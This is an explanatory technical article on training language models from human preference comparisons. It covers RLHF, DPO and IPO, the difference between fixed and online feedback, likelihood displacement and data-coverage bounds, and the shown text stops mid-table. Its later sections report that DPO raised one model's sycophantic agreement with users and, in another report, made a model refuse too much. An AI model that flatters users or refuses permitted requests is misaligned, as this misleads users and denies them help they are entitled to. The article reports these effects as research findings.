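# Fixed human feedback in preference training, and hybrid methods that add online sampling or new feedback

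## How models are trained from human comparisons, and what can stay fixed

Preference training uses human judgements about responses to train a language model. A person reads a prompt and two candidate responses and picks the better one. Developers then use many thousands of these choices to adjust the model so that it writes more of what people chose. They use this method for qualities that people recognise more easily than they can specify, such as tact, clarity or a sensible length. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes preference training as one of three kinds of post-training, which follows a model's initial training on large bodies of text. The other two are instruction tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the model is trained on tasks whose answers a program can check.

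Human judgements are slow and expensive to gather, so most projects collect them before training starts and add none afterwards, as Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. Judgements collected this way are called fixed feedback. Someone who holds a dataset of fixed feedback can add to it by having the model write new responses or by asking people for new judgements. New responses take computing time and new judgements take raters' time, but only the judgements provide further evidence of what the raters prefer.

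### From a rater's choice to a score

A prompt might ask for an explanation of the tides for a ten-year-old. Response A describes the Moon tugging at the water. Response B is correct but full of terms like "gravitational gradient". A rater prefers response A. The prompt, the two responses and the label "A preferred" make up one comparison.

In the classic method this comparison first changes a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Engineers usually start from a copy of the language model and swap the layer that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) for one that outputs the number. They then need a rule that connects numbers with choices, and the usual one comes from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. If r(x, A) is the score of response A to prompt x, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability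 that a rater prefers A to B as

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)),

where the gap is r(x, A) − r(x, B). With a gap of 0 the rater is as likely to pick either response. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the rater prefers A, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds.

The reward model's predictions depend only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding ten points to both scores changes no prediction, so a reward of 4.2 means nothing by itself, and scores for different prompts are not comparable unless someone has set a common baseline. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, shifted their reward model so that answers written by their own labellers scored zero on average.

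Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to assign high probability to the raters' choices. The loss for one comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the response the rater chose. Suppose the rater chose A, and the model starts by scoring A at 0.2 and B at 0.7. The gap, A's score minus B's, is −0.5, so the predicted chance of A is 38% and the loss is 0.97. The gradient pushes A's score up and B's down with a strength of 0.62, the probability the model assigned to B. Once the gap reaches 1, the loss is 0.31 and the push has weakened to 0.27. If 100 raters judged the same pair and 73 of them chose A, the pushes in the two directions would balance at a gap of 1. With a single label there is no opposing push, so a model free to fit that pair alone would keep widening the gap for as long as training lasted.

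Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that their labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. This does not correspond to a Bradley–Terry score gap of 1, which gives each rater a 73% chance of picking A, because two such raters choosing independently would agree only about 61% of the time. Their reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6%. The Bradley–Terry model treats all disagreement as noise around a single scale of quality shared by all raters, so it cannot represent two groups of raters who consistently want different things.

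### The objective

The rater's choice has so far altered the reward model and nothing else. To pass it on to the language model, developers need a statement of what the language model should aim at. From here on the language model in training is the policy, a term from reinforcement learning: for each prompt, it is a probability distribution over all the responses it might write. The standard objective is to find the policy π that maximises

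E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is a response that the policy writes to it, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that response. E is the average over prompts and the policy's own responses. The reference model, π_ref, is normally the same language model before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses the policy writes, and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The positive number β sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat.

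For example, if the policy has become four times as likely as the reference to write a certain response, that response contributes log 4, or about 1.39 nats, to the divergence. At β = 0.1, it needs about 0.14 points of reward to offset the penalty.

The objective also has an exact solution, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) and earlier papers give. The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r(x, y)/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If one response scores one point higher than another, its odds relative to the other grow by a factor of 2.7 when β = 1 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1. With a low β, the policy can therefore nearly eliminate responses that the reward model scores slightly lower, which is wise only if the reward model is right about small differences.

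*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early application of the method to text at OpenAI, gives several reasons for penalising the policy when it moves away from the old model. The penalty keeps some variety in the responses, and it holds the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are valid. It also helped define the task in the experiments on writing style, where Ziegler and colleagues asked raters about style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) adds that a policy that only maximised a safety reward would tend to decline every request.

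### The RLHF pipeline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the procedure that made this objective standard. Ouyang and colleagues used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, with about 40 contractors as labellers and three steps:

1. Labellers wrote example answers, and supervised fine-tuning taught the model to imitate them. This used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Labellers ranked between four and nine model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four yields six comparisons and a ranking of nine yields 36. The team fitted a reward model to these comparisons.
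3. The fine-tuned model wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, adjusted the policy towards higher scores minus the KL penalty.

The comparison about tides affects the policy in the last step. The policy writes a new explanation for children, perhaps one that no rater has seen. The reward model, trained on A and B and thousands of other pairs, gives it a high score, and PPO makes the policy more likely to produce those words. The effect on behaviour was large. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

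The prompts in the last step had no human labels. The policy generated many thousands of new responses to them, and all the feedback came from a reward model whose training had ended before PPO began. Ouyang and colleagues noted that a team can repeat the second and third steps, with labellers comparing responses from the improved policy. They did some of this, but most of their comparisons were of responses from the supervised models.

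Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, pursues the same objective by training the policy directly on stored pairs of responses. Its loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one in each pair, so DPO needs no separate reward model and generates no responses during training.

### Four things to fix or refresh

A preference-training run has four ingredients, and each can stay as it was at the start or change along the way.

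Prompts are the requests the model responds to. Responses may come from a stored set or from the policy as it trains. Human labels are the judgements that people have made. The judge labels new responses in place of people, and is either a reward model fitted to the human comparisons or a second language model instructed to choose the better of two responses. The table shows the usual arrangement in four training regimes.

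| Regime | Prompts | Responses | Human labels | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on stored data | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | None |
| RLHF with a reward model (often called "online") | Fixed pool | **New** | Fixed | Fixed once fitted |
| Iterative DPO with a judge | Fixed pool | **New** | Fixed, or none | Fixed |
| Training with newly collected human labels | Fixed pool or new | **New** | **New** | Refitted, if there is one |

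People most often misread the row for RLHF. Ordinary "online" RLHF samples new responses while its human feedback stays fixed. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) stress in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* that the reward model in online RLHF is trained on the same comparisons that an offline method would use directly. Online training in robotics or games usually draws on a true source of reward, whereas online RLHF draws on a model of the old labels. Scoring more responses with that model adds no new information about what raters like.

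In each round of iterative DPO, the policy writes pairs of responses, the judge labels them, and a DPO update follows. In the version that Guo and colleagues tested, each round is a single training step and the judge is a larger language model, whose labels may not match those the raters would give. In semi-online training, the copy of the policy that writes the responses is refreshed less often, after a set number of updates.

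Using a fixed set of rated prompts limits training less than it might seem, because any method with a judge can also train on prompts that no rater has seen, as Ouyang and colleagues did in their PPO step. DPO on stored data cannot do this, because its loss requires a labelled pair for each prompt.

If raters compared responses from the starting model, a fixed reward model learns from that model's responses but is then used to score those of a policy that has since changed. Guo and colleagues call this the most common practice in RLHF. Its weakness is partly a problem of coverage, meaning how well the responses in the data represent those the policy later writes.

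Only new human labels can correct the judge with evidence from people. Xiong and colleagues report that Anthropic and the developers of Llama 2 typically repeated the RLHF process weekly, collecting new crowdworker comparisons for each new model. Research on this process often uses no crowdworkers. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) simulated the raters with a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The simulator scored two responses, converted the scores into a Bradley–Terry probability, and used that probability to choose between them at random. It was itself a fixed judge, but it took the place of human raters. The algorithms could query it about new responses and had to fit their own reward models to its choices.

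### What "offline" and "on-policy" mean

A response is on-policy if the current policy generated it, and off-policy if it came from another model, a person or an older version of the policy. An offline method trains only on stored responses and labels. In online sampling, the policy produces new responses during training, and either people or a model can label them.

The online/offline and on-policy/off-policy distinctions overlap so much that writers often merge them. *Humanline* (2025) uses "online" to mean both online and on-policy, and "offline" to mean both offline and off-policy. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, rightly keep the distinctions separate, because they don't always match. Stored responses from the starting model are on-policy at the first update but off-policy afterward, because the policy has changed. Online training becomes partly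 off-policy when it mixes stored responses with new ones, or when the copy of the model that generates responses lags behind the copy being trained.

The word "offline" causes a more serious confusion, because much of the literature applies it only to the human labels, even when the policy generates new responses during training. Ziegler and colleagues already used it this way in 2019. In their offline runs, raters compared only samples from the original language model. In their online runs, raters kept labelling samples from the changing policy, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times. PPO generated about two million responses in both cases. Xiong and colleagues use the term "offline PPO" and define the offline setting by the absence of further interaction with humans. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) also distinguish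 offline from online by how the preference data arrive. So does *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026), where offline RLHF learns from a fixed log of the starting policy's responses. Asghari and colleagues use "offline RLHF" for a method that collects every label on the starting model's responses, fits a reward model, and then optimises the policy on its own samples.

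Guo and colleagues always call that last step online. Tang and colleagues agree, and the survey by Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, lists RLHF with PPO among the online methods. The same procedure (label once, fit a reward model, run PPO) therefore goes by both names.

This difference affects what a result means for someone with a dataset and a budget. Tang and colleagues report that online training, which uses new responses, beats offline training, which uses stored ones, when both rely on the same human labels. Asghari and colleagues also report that online training does better, but theirs received new labels too, so the gain doesn't show that sampling alone would have been enough. The quickest way to check whether the human feedback was fixed is to look up which model wrote the responses that the raters saw.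 If it was always the starting model, the feedback was fixed, whatever the paper's title calls the method.

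## Training on a fixed set of comparisons

DPO is the usual way to train on stored comparisons, and a run has five steps.

1. Choose the dataset of comparisons. In the recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, the reference model writes both responses and people label them, but many teams reuse public data that other models wrote.
2. Choose the reference model, or fit one. It is normally the supervised fine-tuned model that wrote the responses. If nobody has that model, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a substitute on the chosen responses alone, so that it resembles the source of the data. They did this for Anthropic's 170,000 dialogues, each of which ends in two responses from an unknown model.
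3. Compute the reference model's log-probabilities. A response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. One pass over the data yields two numbers per pair. They never change, so a program can store them and unload the reference model.
4. Minimise the loss, starting from a copy of the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1, batches of 64 and a learning rate of one millionth by default.
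5. Select a checkpoint. Developers let several saved versions of the policy answer held-out prompts and compare the results. The team behind *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open models, chose by benchmark scores and then by reading answers to informal test questions.

### Deriving the DPO loss

Written as a formula, with π* for the best policy, the exact solution of the standard objective is

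π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The divisor Z(x), called the partition function, is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible response to the prompt. Solving this equation for r and substituting the result into the objective shows why no policy does better. For each prompt, the objective becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*.

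The formula is of little direct use, because nobody can compute Z(x). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^50 possible responses of just ten tokens. Rafailov and colleagues got round the sum by reading the formula backwards, as an expression for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Now take a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between their rewards. Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the response, so the same term β log Z(x) stands in both rewards and the subtraction removes it. What remains is

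P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(β log[π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The last step is to put the policy in training, π, in the place of the unknown π*, and to maximise the probability of the choices that the raters made. The loss for one pair is

L_DPO = −log σ(β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]).

This is the reward model's loss from classic RLHF, with β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] as the score. This score is called the implicit reward, and the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards is the margin. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the substitution loses no generality. As long as the reference model gives every response some probability, each reward function corresponds to exactly one policy, up to a constant per prompt that cannot be inferred from comparisons.

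The gradient raises log π(y_w|x) and lowers log π(y_l|x). As with a reward model, the gradient shrinks as the margin grows, and here β also scales it. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this weighting, the model could degenerate.

### One loss, two very different policies

Suppose β = 0.1 and, relative to the reference model, training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 nats and lowered that of the rejected response by 3. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5. The predicted chance that a rater prefers the chosen response is σ(0.5), or 62%, and the loss is 0.47. Before training, both implicit rewards were zero, the predicted chance was 50%, and the loss was 0.69.

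Another policy might have log-ratios of −10 and −15. Its implicit rewards are −1.0 and −1.5, so the margin is again 0.5, the prediction 62% and the loss 0.47. But the first policy is about seven times as likely as the reference model to produce the chosen response, while the second is e^10, or about 22,000, times less likely. People usually watch the margin and the share of pairs ranked correctly during a run, but these are the same for both policies, as is the loss, so the log-probability of the chosen response has to be plotted separately.

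### IPO

On a pair with a single label, the DPO loss has the same flaw as the reward model's loss, because a wider gap between the two responses always lowers it. At β = 0.1, widening the gap between the two log-ratios from 5 nats to 50 lowers the loss from 0.47 to 0.007. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, attribute the problem to converting preferences into rewards. If 80% of raters would prefer one response, but the few who saw the pair all chose it, the observed preference is 100%. A Bradley–Terry reward can match that only with an infinite gap, and the optimal policy then gives the rejected response a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. They argue that classic RLHF suffers less because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps it from fitting such labels fully.

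Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the probability of winning a comparison instead of its log-odds, and a probability cannot exceed 1. Written with β for the strength of the penalty, the loss for one pair is, up to a constant factor,

L_IPO = (h − 1/(2β))², where h = log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)].

IPO thus gives the gap h a finite target and penalizes overshooting it as much as falling short. In a toy problem with two responses, a uniform reference model and a rater who always prefers the first response, DPO drives that response's probability to 100% at every β. IPO stops at 62% when β = 1 and at 99.3% when β = 0.1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on problems with a few possible responses and left language models to later work.

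At β = 0.1 the target for h is 5, so both policies in the worked example have an IPO loss of zero. IPO limits how far apart the two responses move, but neither IPO nor DPO keeps the policy's probability for any given response near the reference model's, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out. The hybrid method HyPO therefore adds a KL penalty measured on the policy's own samples.

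### Why both responses lose probability

In practice, the average log-probability of the chosen responses often falls below its starting value even as the loss goes down. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

Part of the fall in log-probability is arithmetic. If the reference model generated the responses, the average log-ratio over chosen and rejected responses together equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive. Any policy that differs from the reference model must therefore assign lower log-probability, on average, to that model's responses. The shape of the logarithm also contributes to the fall. Halving a probability of 0.02 changes its logarithm as much as doubling it does, but halving shifts only 0.01 of probability, while doubling shifts 0.02. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the rejected response comes to dominate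 the update for this reason. When both responses become less likely, the probability they lose goes to responses outside the dataset.

The problem is worse when the two responses are similar. *DPO-Shift* (2025) describes the usual case, in which the two texts mean nearly the same thing and an update that makes one less likely also makes the other less likely. Razin and colleagues explained the mechanism for one-token responses. A language model has an output vector for each token, and the DPO update moves in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. The vectors for "No" and "Never" presumably share whatever encodes negation, so subtraction removes it, and what remains can point towards "Yes". In their experiments, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often sharply raised the probability of "Yes". The update from one pair can also change the likelihood of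 related responses in other pairs, as *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found.

Published reward curves can be misread as showing displacement. *ACPO* (2026), a study of vision-language models, reports that under DPO the implicit reward of chosen responses rose briefly and then fell to about +2, while that of rejected responses fell to −25. Because the chosen responses still had a positive implicit reward, they were more likely than under the reference model, so no displacement had occurred by Razin and colleagues' definition.

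### When the fall does harm

A drop in the probability of one exact text may not matter, since the policy may have shifted to a paraphrase or to something better. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on single prompts to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as little as 0.03. The tokens that gained probability included lowercase "yes", which is harmless. But when they trained the model to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the tokens that gained included "No" and "Never". The researchers think displacement is often benign in general instruction following, where DPO has a good record.

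DPO can make a model refuse unsafe prompts less often even when the training data favours refusals. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts, used a judge that favoured refusals to choose between them, and ran DPO. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of a similar one. The model's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%. DPO can also hurt performance on mathematics and reasoning for a related reason. Only a few responses to such a prompt are correct, so when a correct response loses probability, that probability is likely to move to a wrong one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several earlier studies in which DPO lowered scores on these tasks.

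Razin and colleagues' CHES score can identify the risky pairs before training. It sums the model's internal vectors along the chosen response to get s_w and along the rejected one to get s_l, then computes ⟨s_w, s_l⟩ − ‖s_w‖². A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. When the researchers trained on subsets of 512 pairs with different scores, chosen responses lost more probability in the subsets with higher scores. The number of edits between the two texts did not usefully predict this loss. In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them.

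A second remedy is to add to the loss an ordinary supervised term that rewards the policy for keeping the chosen response likely. This also prevented the collapse in refusals, though it raised them less than filtering did. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studied DPO with such a term and found that the fall in chosen likelihood was largely absent. There is less evidence that other changes to the loss help. The same paper cites a 2026 comparison in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after correcting for the number of tests.

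### What makes offline training stable and cheap

DPO is stable because its training target is fixed. The pairs, labels and reference log-probabilities stay the same throughout training, so training is ordinary classification. In PPO, each update changes the responses that the next update learns from. PPO also needs a baseline, an estimate of the typical reward for each prompt, to compare each response's reward against. Rafailov and colleagues show that this baseline has the same role as the partition function. Without it the gradient is noisy, but a learned baseline can be hard to train. DPO doesn't need a baseline because the partition function cancels out.

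Offline training saves compute mostly because it doesn't generate any text. A model writes a response one token at a time, but it can compute the log-probabilities of a finished response in a single parallel pass. *Olmo 3* reports how much compute generation used in its reinforcement-learning stage, where responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter model, 20 machines generated responses and 8 trained on them, and the training machines still spent 75% of their time waiting. Generation took about 5 times as much compute as training for this model, and about 14 times as much for the 7-billion-parameter model. The ratio would be smaller for short chat answers.

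DPO also saves work and memory because it needs neither a reward model nor the value network that PPO uses for its baseline. Runs are easy to repeat, since two runs with the same data, order and random seed differ only by numerical noise. If the results change after someone alters only β, β is the cause. In online training, a small early difference changes all the data that follow.

Finally, a developer can inspect and fix the data before training. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) scored several open DPO datasets with reward models, kept the high-quality pairs with reliable labels, and produced a mixture that outperformed larger individual datasets. The CHES filter also removes pairs before training, and it needs only one pass over the data.

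Early results suggested that training this way did not reduce quality. Rafailov and colleagues ran 22 configurations on a task of writing positive film reviews. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO had access to the true reward. On summaries of Reddit posts, a GPT-4 judge preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. However, these models had at most 6 billion parameters, and a later comparison by Tang and colleagues favoured online training.

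### The instabilities that remain

DPO can reduce a model's accuracy even when its loss converges normally. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes this happening in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many sub-networks. After DPO, the model's benchmark accuracy was lower than the supervised model's. The same recipe had caused no trouble on a conventional model. The developers suspected the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly over the sub-networks. These mechanisms had suited the higher learning rates of earlier stages. When the developers switched them off, DPO improved response quality and preserved reasoning.

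Repeated passes over the data are a more common problem. Each pass widens the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, and with only one label per pair, no opposing label narrows it. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked individual chosen responses through four epochs. Of those that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three. The exact figure comes from only one setting, but it suggests that further epochs seldom reverse a decline. *Olmo 3* trained for one epoch and found early stopping important enough to tune the dataset size alongside the learning rate.

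β and the learning rate need tuning together. To reach a margin of 0.5, the log-ratios must move 5 nats apart at β = 0.1 but only 1 nat at β = 0.5, so a small β lets the policy travel much further before the push weakens. The learning rate and the number of steps decide how much of that distance it covers. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.5 for summaries and 0.1 elsewhere, and the best value for a new dataset is a matter for experiment.

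### Offline stages in recent open models

Open-model reports from 2025 and 2026 still describe an offline preference stage, usually after supervised fine-tuning and often before reinforcement learning, but the comparisons are now largely synthetic. For its reasoning models, the *Olmo 3* team built 200,000 pairs without asking anyone to judge them. The team used Qwen3 32B to write every chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B to write every rejected one, assuming that the larger model's answer is better. The table gives scores before and after DPO on some of the benchmarks.

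| Benchmark | 7B, before | 7B, after | 32B, before | 32B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 66.2 | 70.7 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.6 | 95.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 81.9 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 69.1 | 78.6 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 74.9 | 74.8 | 85.3 | 85.2 |
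| IFEval (precise instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 83.9 | 80.6 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 30.0 | 28.3 | 37.0 | 34.4 |

The gains in programming are much larger than the noise, since repeated evaluations of one model on LiveCodeBench vary by about 0.3 points. The losses on IFEval, where repeated evaluations vary by 0.9 points, also look real, though reinforcement learning later more than reversed them. The most informative result is that further supervised training on Qwen3 32B's responses made the model worse, but training on the same responses helped when each was paired with a bad one. Reinforcement learning also improved the model more after DPO than directly after supervised fine-tuning.

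Pairs like these can teach a model unintended behavior. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined an Olmo 3 model whose DPO data combined 125,000 pairs that favored a large model's response over a small model's, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. The 7B model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training on only the judged pairs led to less sycophancy than training on only the other pairs. The benchmarks in the table would not reveal such a change.

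The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a more mixed dataset of over 100,000 pairs. An in-house reward model scored responses to writing prompts, while people constructed and labelled the instruction-following pairs. For safety, the team first used human-written refusals as the chosen responses. The model assigned these refusals low probability, and training on them made it refuse too much and lose other skills. Refusals that the model generated under a system prompt had neither effect. Razin and colleagues had found that human-labelled responses from a range of other models worked well for teaching refusals, but they measured only refusals, so refusing too much would have counted as success.

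Zhao and colleagues think offline preference training mostly reshapes behaviour the model is already capable of, and the results in *Sequent-Prover* (2026) fit this view. The paper compares DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the same problems, using models that write machine-checkable logical arguments. At 4 billion parameters, both versions solved 7,213 problems at least once, while the DPO version alone solved another 25 and the supervised version alone another 8. Reliability improved more clearly, with the share of answers that were both correct and verified rising by 4.6 percentage points at 27 billion parameters.

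## How missing responses in the data mislead offline training

When DPO lowers the total probability of a compared pair, that probability can move to any other response, and the loss does not depend on which one. A policy can therefore fit every stored comparison and still mostly generate responses that no rater has seen.

### Two policies that fit the same data

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The reference model writes A with probability 0.6, B with 0.399 and C with 0.001. Raters have compared A with B many times, and two thirds of them prefer A. They have never seen C. Even 500 pairs sampled from the reference model have a 37% chance of not including it. The table shows two policies that would fit these comparisons.

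| | A | B | C | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.6 | 0.399 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Policy P | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 nats |
| Policy Q | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.9 | 5.9 nats |

P and Q both write A three times as often as B, while the reference model writes A about 1.5 times as often as B. The DPO and IPO losses depend only on how much a policy changes this ratio from the reference model's, so P and Q have the same DPO loss and the same IPO loss at every β. At β = 1, both policies also predict a 67% chance that a rater prefers A, which matches the raters.

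Q generates C 90% of the time. Its implicit reward for C is 8.9 points higher than for A, which implies that more than 99.9% of raters would choose C over A. That could be correct, but no rater has compared the two. If C is about as good as B, the best policy at β = 1 gives C a probability of 0.0006 and is otherwise similar to P. Collecting more comparisons of A with B would not show how good C is.

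This argument uses three facts. Comparisons constrain only the relative probabilities of the responses being compared. Probabilities sum to one, so any probability that A and B lose goes to C. An offline method never samples from the policy, so C never enters the loss, however often the policy would generate it. Concluding that training will end up at Q requires a further, more doubtful premise.

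### Global and local coverage

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) contains an early version of this example. The reference model splits its probability between two responses and gives a third zero probability. After training on a single comparison, the DPO loss permits a policy that writes the third response 90% of the time. The KL penalty in PPO rules that policy out, because its divergence from the reference model is infinite. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) object that the example needs raters who always make the same choice, which in the Bradley–Terry model means an infinite reward gap. They ask how much the data must cover when rewards are finite and have been learned well.

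Their measure is the probability that a policy writes a response, divided by the probability that the model that supplied the data, here the reference model, writes it. Global coverage with constant G means that this ratio never exceeds G for any response and any policy. In the example, G is 1,000 because a policy could write C every time. For real text, G is vastly larger. If the reference model gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so the ratio for a policy that always writes it is about 10³⁰.

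Local coverage limits the same ratio to L, but only for policies within a chosen KL divergence of the reference model. Within 0.05 nats, a policy can give C a probability of at most about 2.3%, so L is about 23. Within 1 nat, the maximum is about 22%, so L is about 220.

### Why DPO needs more coverage than RLHF

Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail without global coverage even when it has learned the rewards almost perfectly. Suppose the reference model never writes C. If we lower the best policy's implicit rewards for A and B by 0.01 each, the rewards are still accurate to within 0.01 on everything the reference model writes. But at β = 0.1, A and B each lose almost a tenth of their probability, and that probability must go to C. Because the reference model gives C zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite and the policy's value on the standard objective is minus infinity.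 IPO can fail in the same way even if training minimises its loss exactly, because that loss fixes only the ratio between A and B, not their total probability.

Language models never give a response a probability of exactly zero, so the infinity is an artefact of the construction, and the finite version is more informative. Song and colleagues show that DPO's shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to G√ε, where ε is the mean squared error of its implicit reward over the reference model's responses. They first show that the shortfall can't exceed the average error in the reward difference between a response drawn from the best policy and one drawn from the DPO policy. They then bound this error by taking pairs from the reference model, where the error is small, and reweighting them to match the distribution of pairs from the two policies. The weights can be large, but global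 coverage limits them.

The example shows why such a factor is needed. If C is only as good as B, policy Q overrates C by 9.6 points relative to A. But the reference model produces C so rarely that this error adds only about 0.09 to the mean squared error.

In RLHF, the reward model's scores are usually bounded because developers clip or normalise them. If every score lies between −R′ and R′, the trained policy can be at most 2R′/β nats from the reference model. The reference model scores at least −R′ and has no penalty, while no policy scores above R′, so a policy with a penalty above 2R′ would do worse than the reference model. The proof therefore has to cover only policies within that distance, and the shortfall is at most proportional to L√ε. DPO's implicit reward has no such natural bound.

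RLHF uses the same human labels, but its bounded scores and a KL penalty computed on the policy's own samples protect it. If PPO reached Q, nine in ten samples would be C, and each would add log 900, or 6.8 nats, to the measured divergence. Song and colleagues' HyPO adds this KL penalty to DPO.

The bound helps less when β is small. Suppose a faulty reward model gives C the top score of 1 and gives A and B the bottom score of −1. At β = 1, the resulting policy produces C 0.7% of the time. At β = 0.1, a common setting, it produces C almost every time. The bound on the divergence is then 20 nats, but a policy that always produces C is only 6.9 nats from the reference model, so local coverage is as strict a requirement as global coverage. RLHF's guarantee is never worse than DPO's, but it may be hardly any better when β is small.

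### What new labels change

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, study the effect of also labeling responses from the improving policy. They use a simplified language model in which each response has a fixed list of numerical features, and one weight per feature determines the policy. The target policy's weights lie within a distance R of the starting model's, and the error ε is the distance that remains after training. Here, a coverage of 1,000 means that, in some direction, the variance of the features is 1,000 times as large among the target policy's responses as in the data. Pairs from the starting model then carry little information about that direction.

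Their first theorem limits every offline method, whatever loss it uses. In the worst case, a learner that sees only pairs from the starting model needs at least about coverage/ε² comparisons to reach an error of ε. The limit still applies if the learner fits a reward model to those pairs and then samples from the policy. On-policy DPO, which collects labels on a new batch of pairs from the current policy each round, needs about R²/ε² or coverage × ln(R/ε) comparisons, whichever is larger. The table uses a coverage of 1,000 and R = 4, and leaves out constants and minor logarithmic factors.

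| Error ε | Comparisons, offline | Comparisons, on-policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 3,700 |
| 0.05 | 400,000 | 6,400 |
| 0.01 | 10,000,000 | 160,000 |

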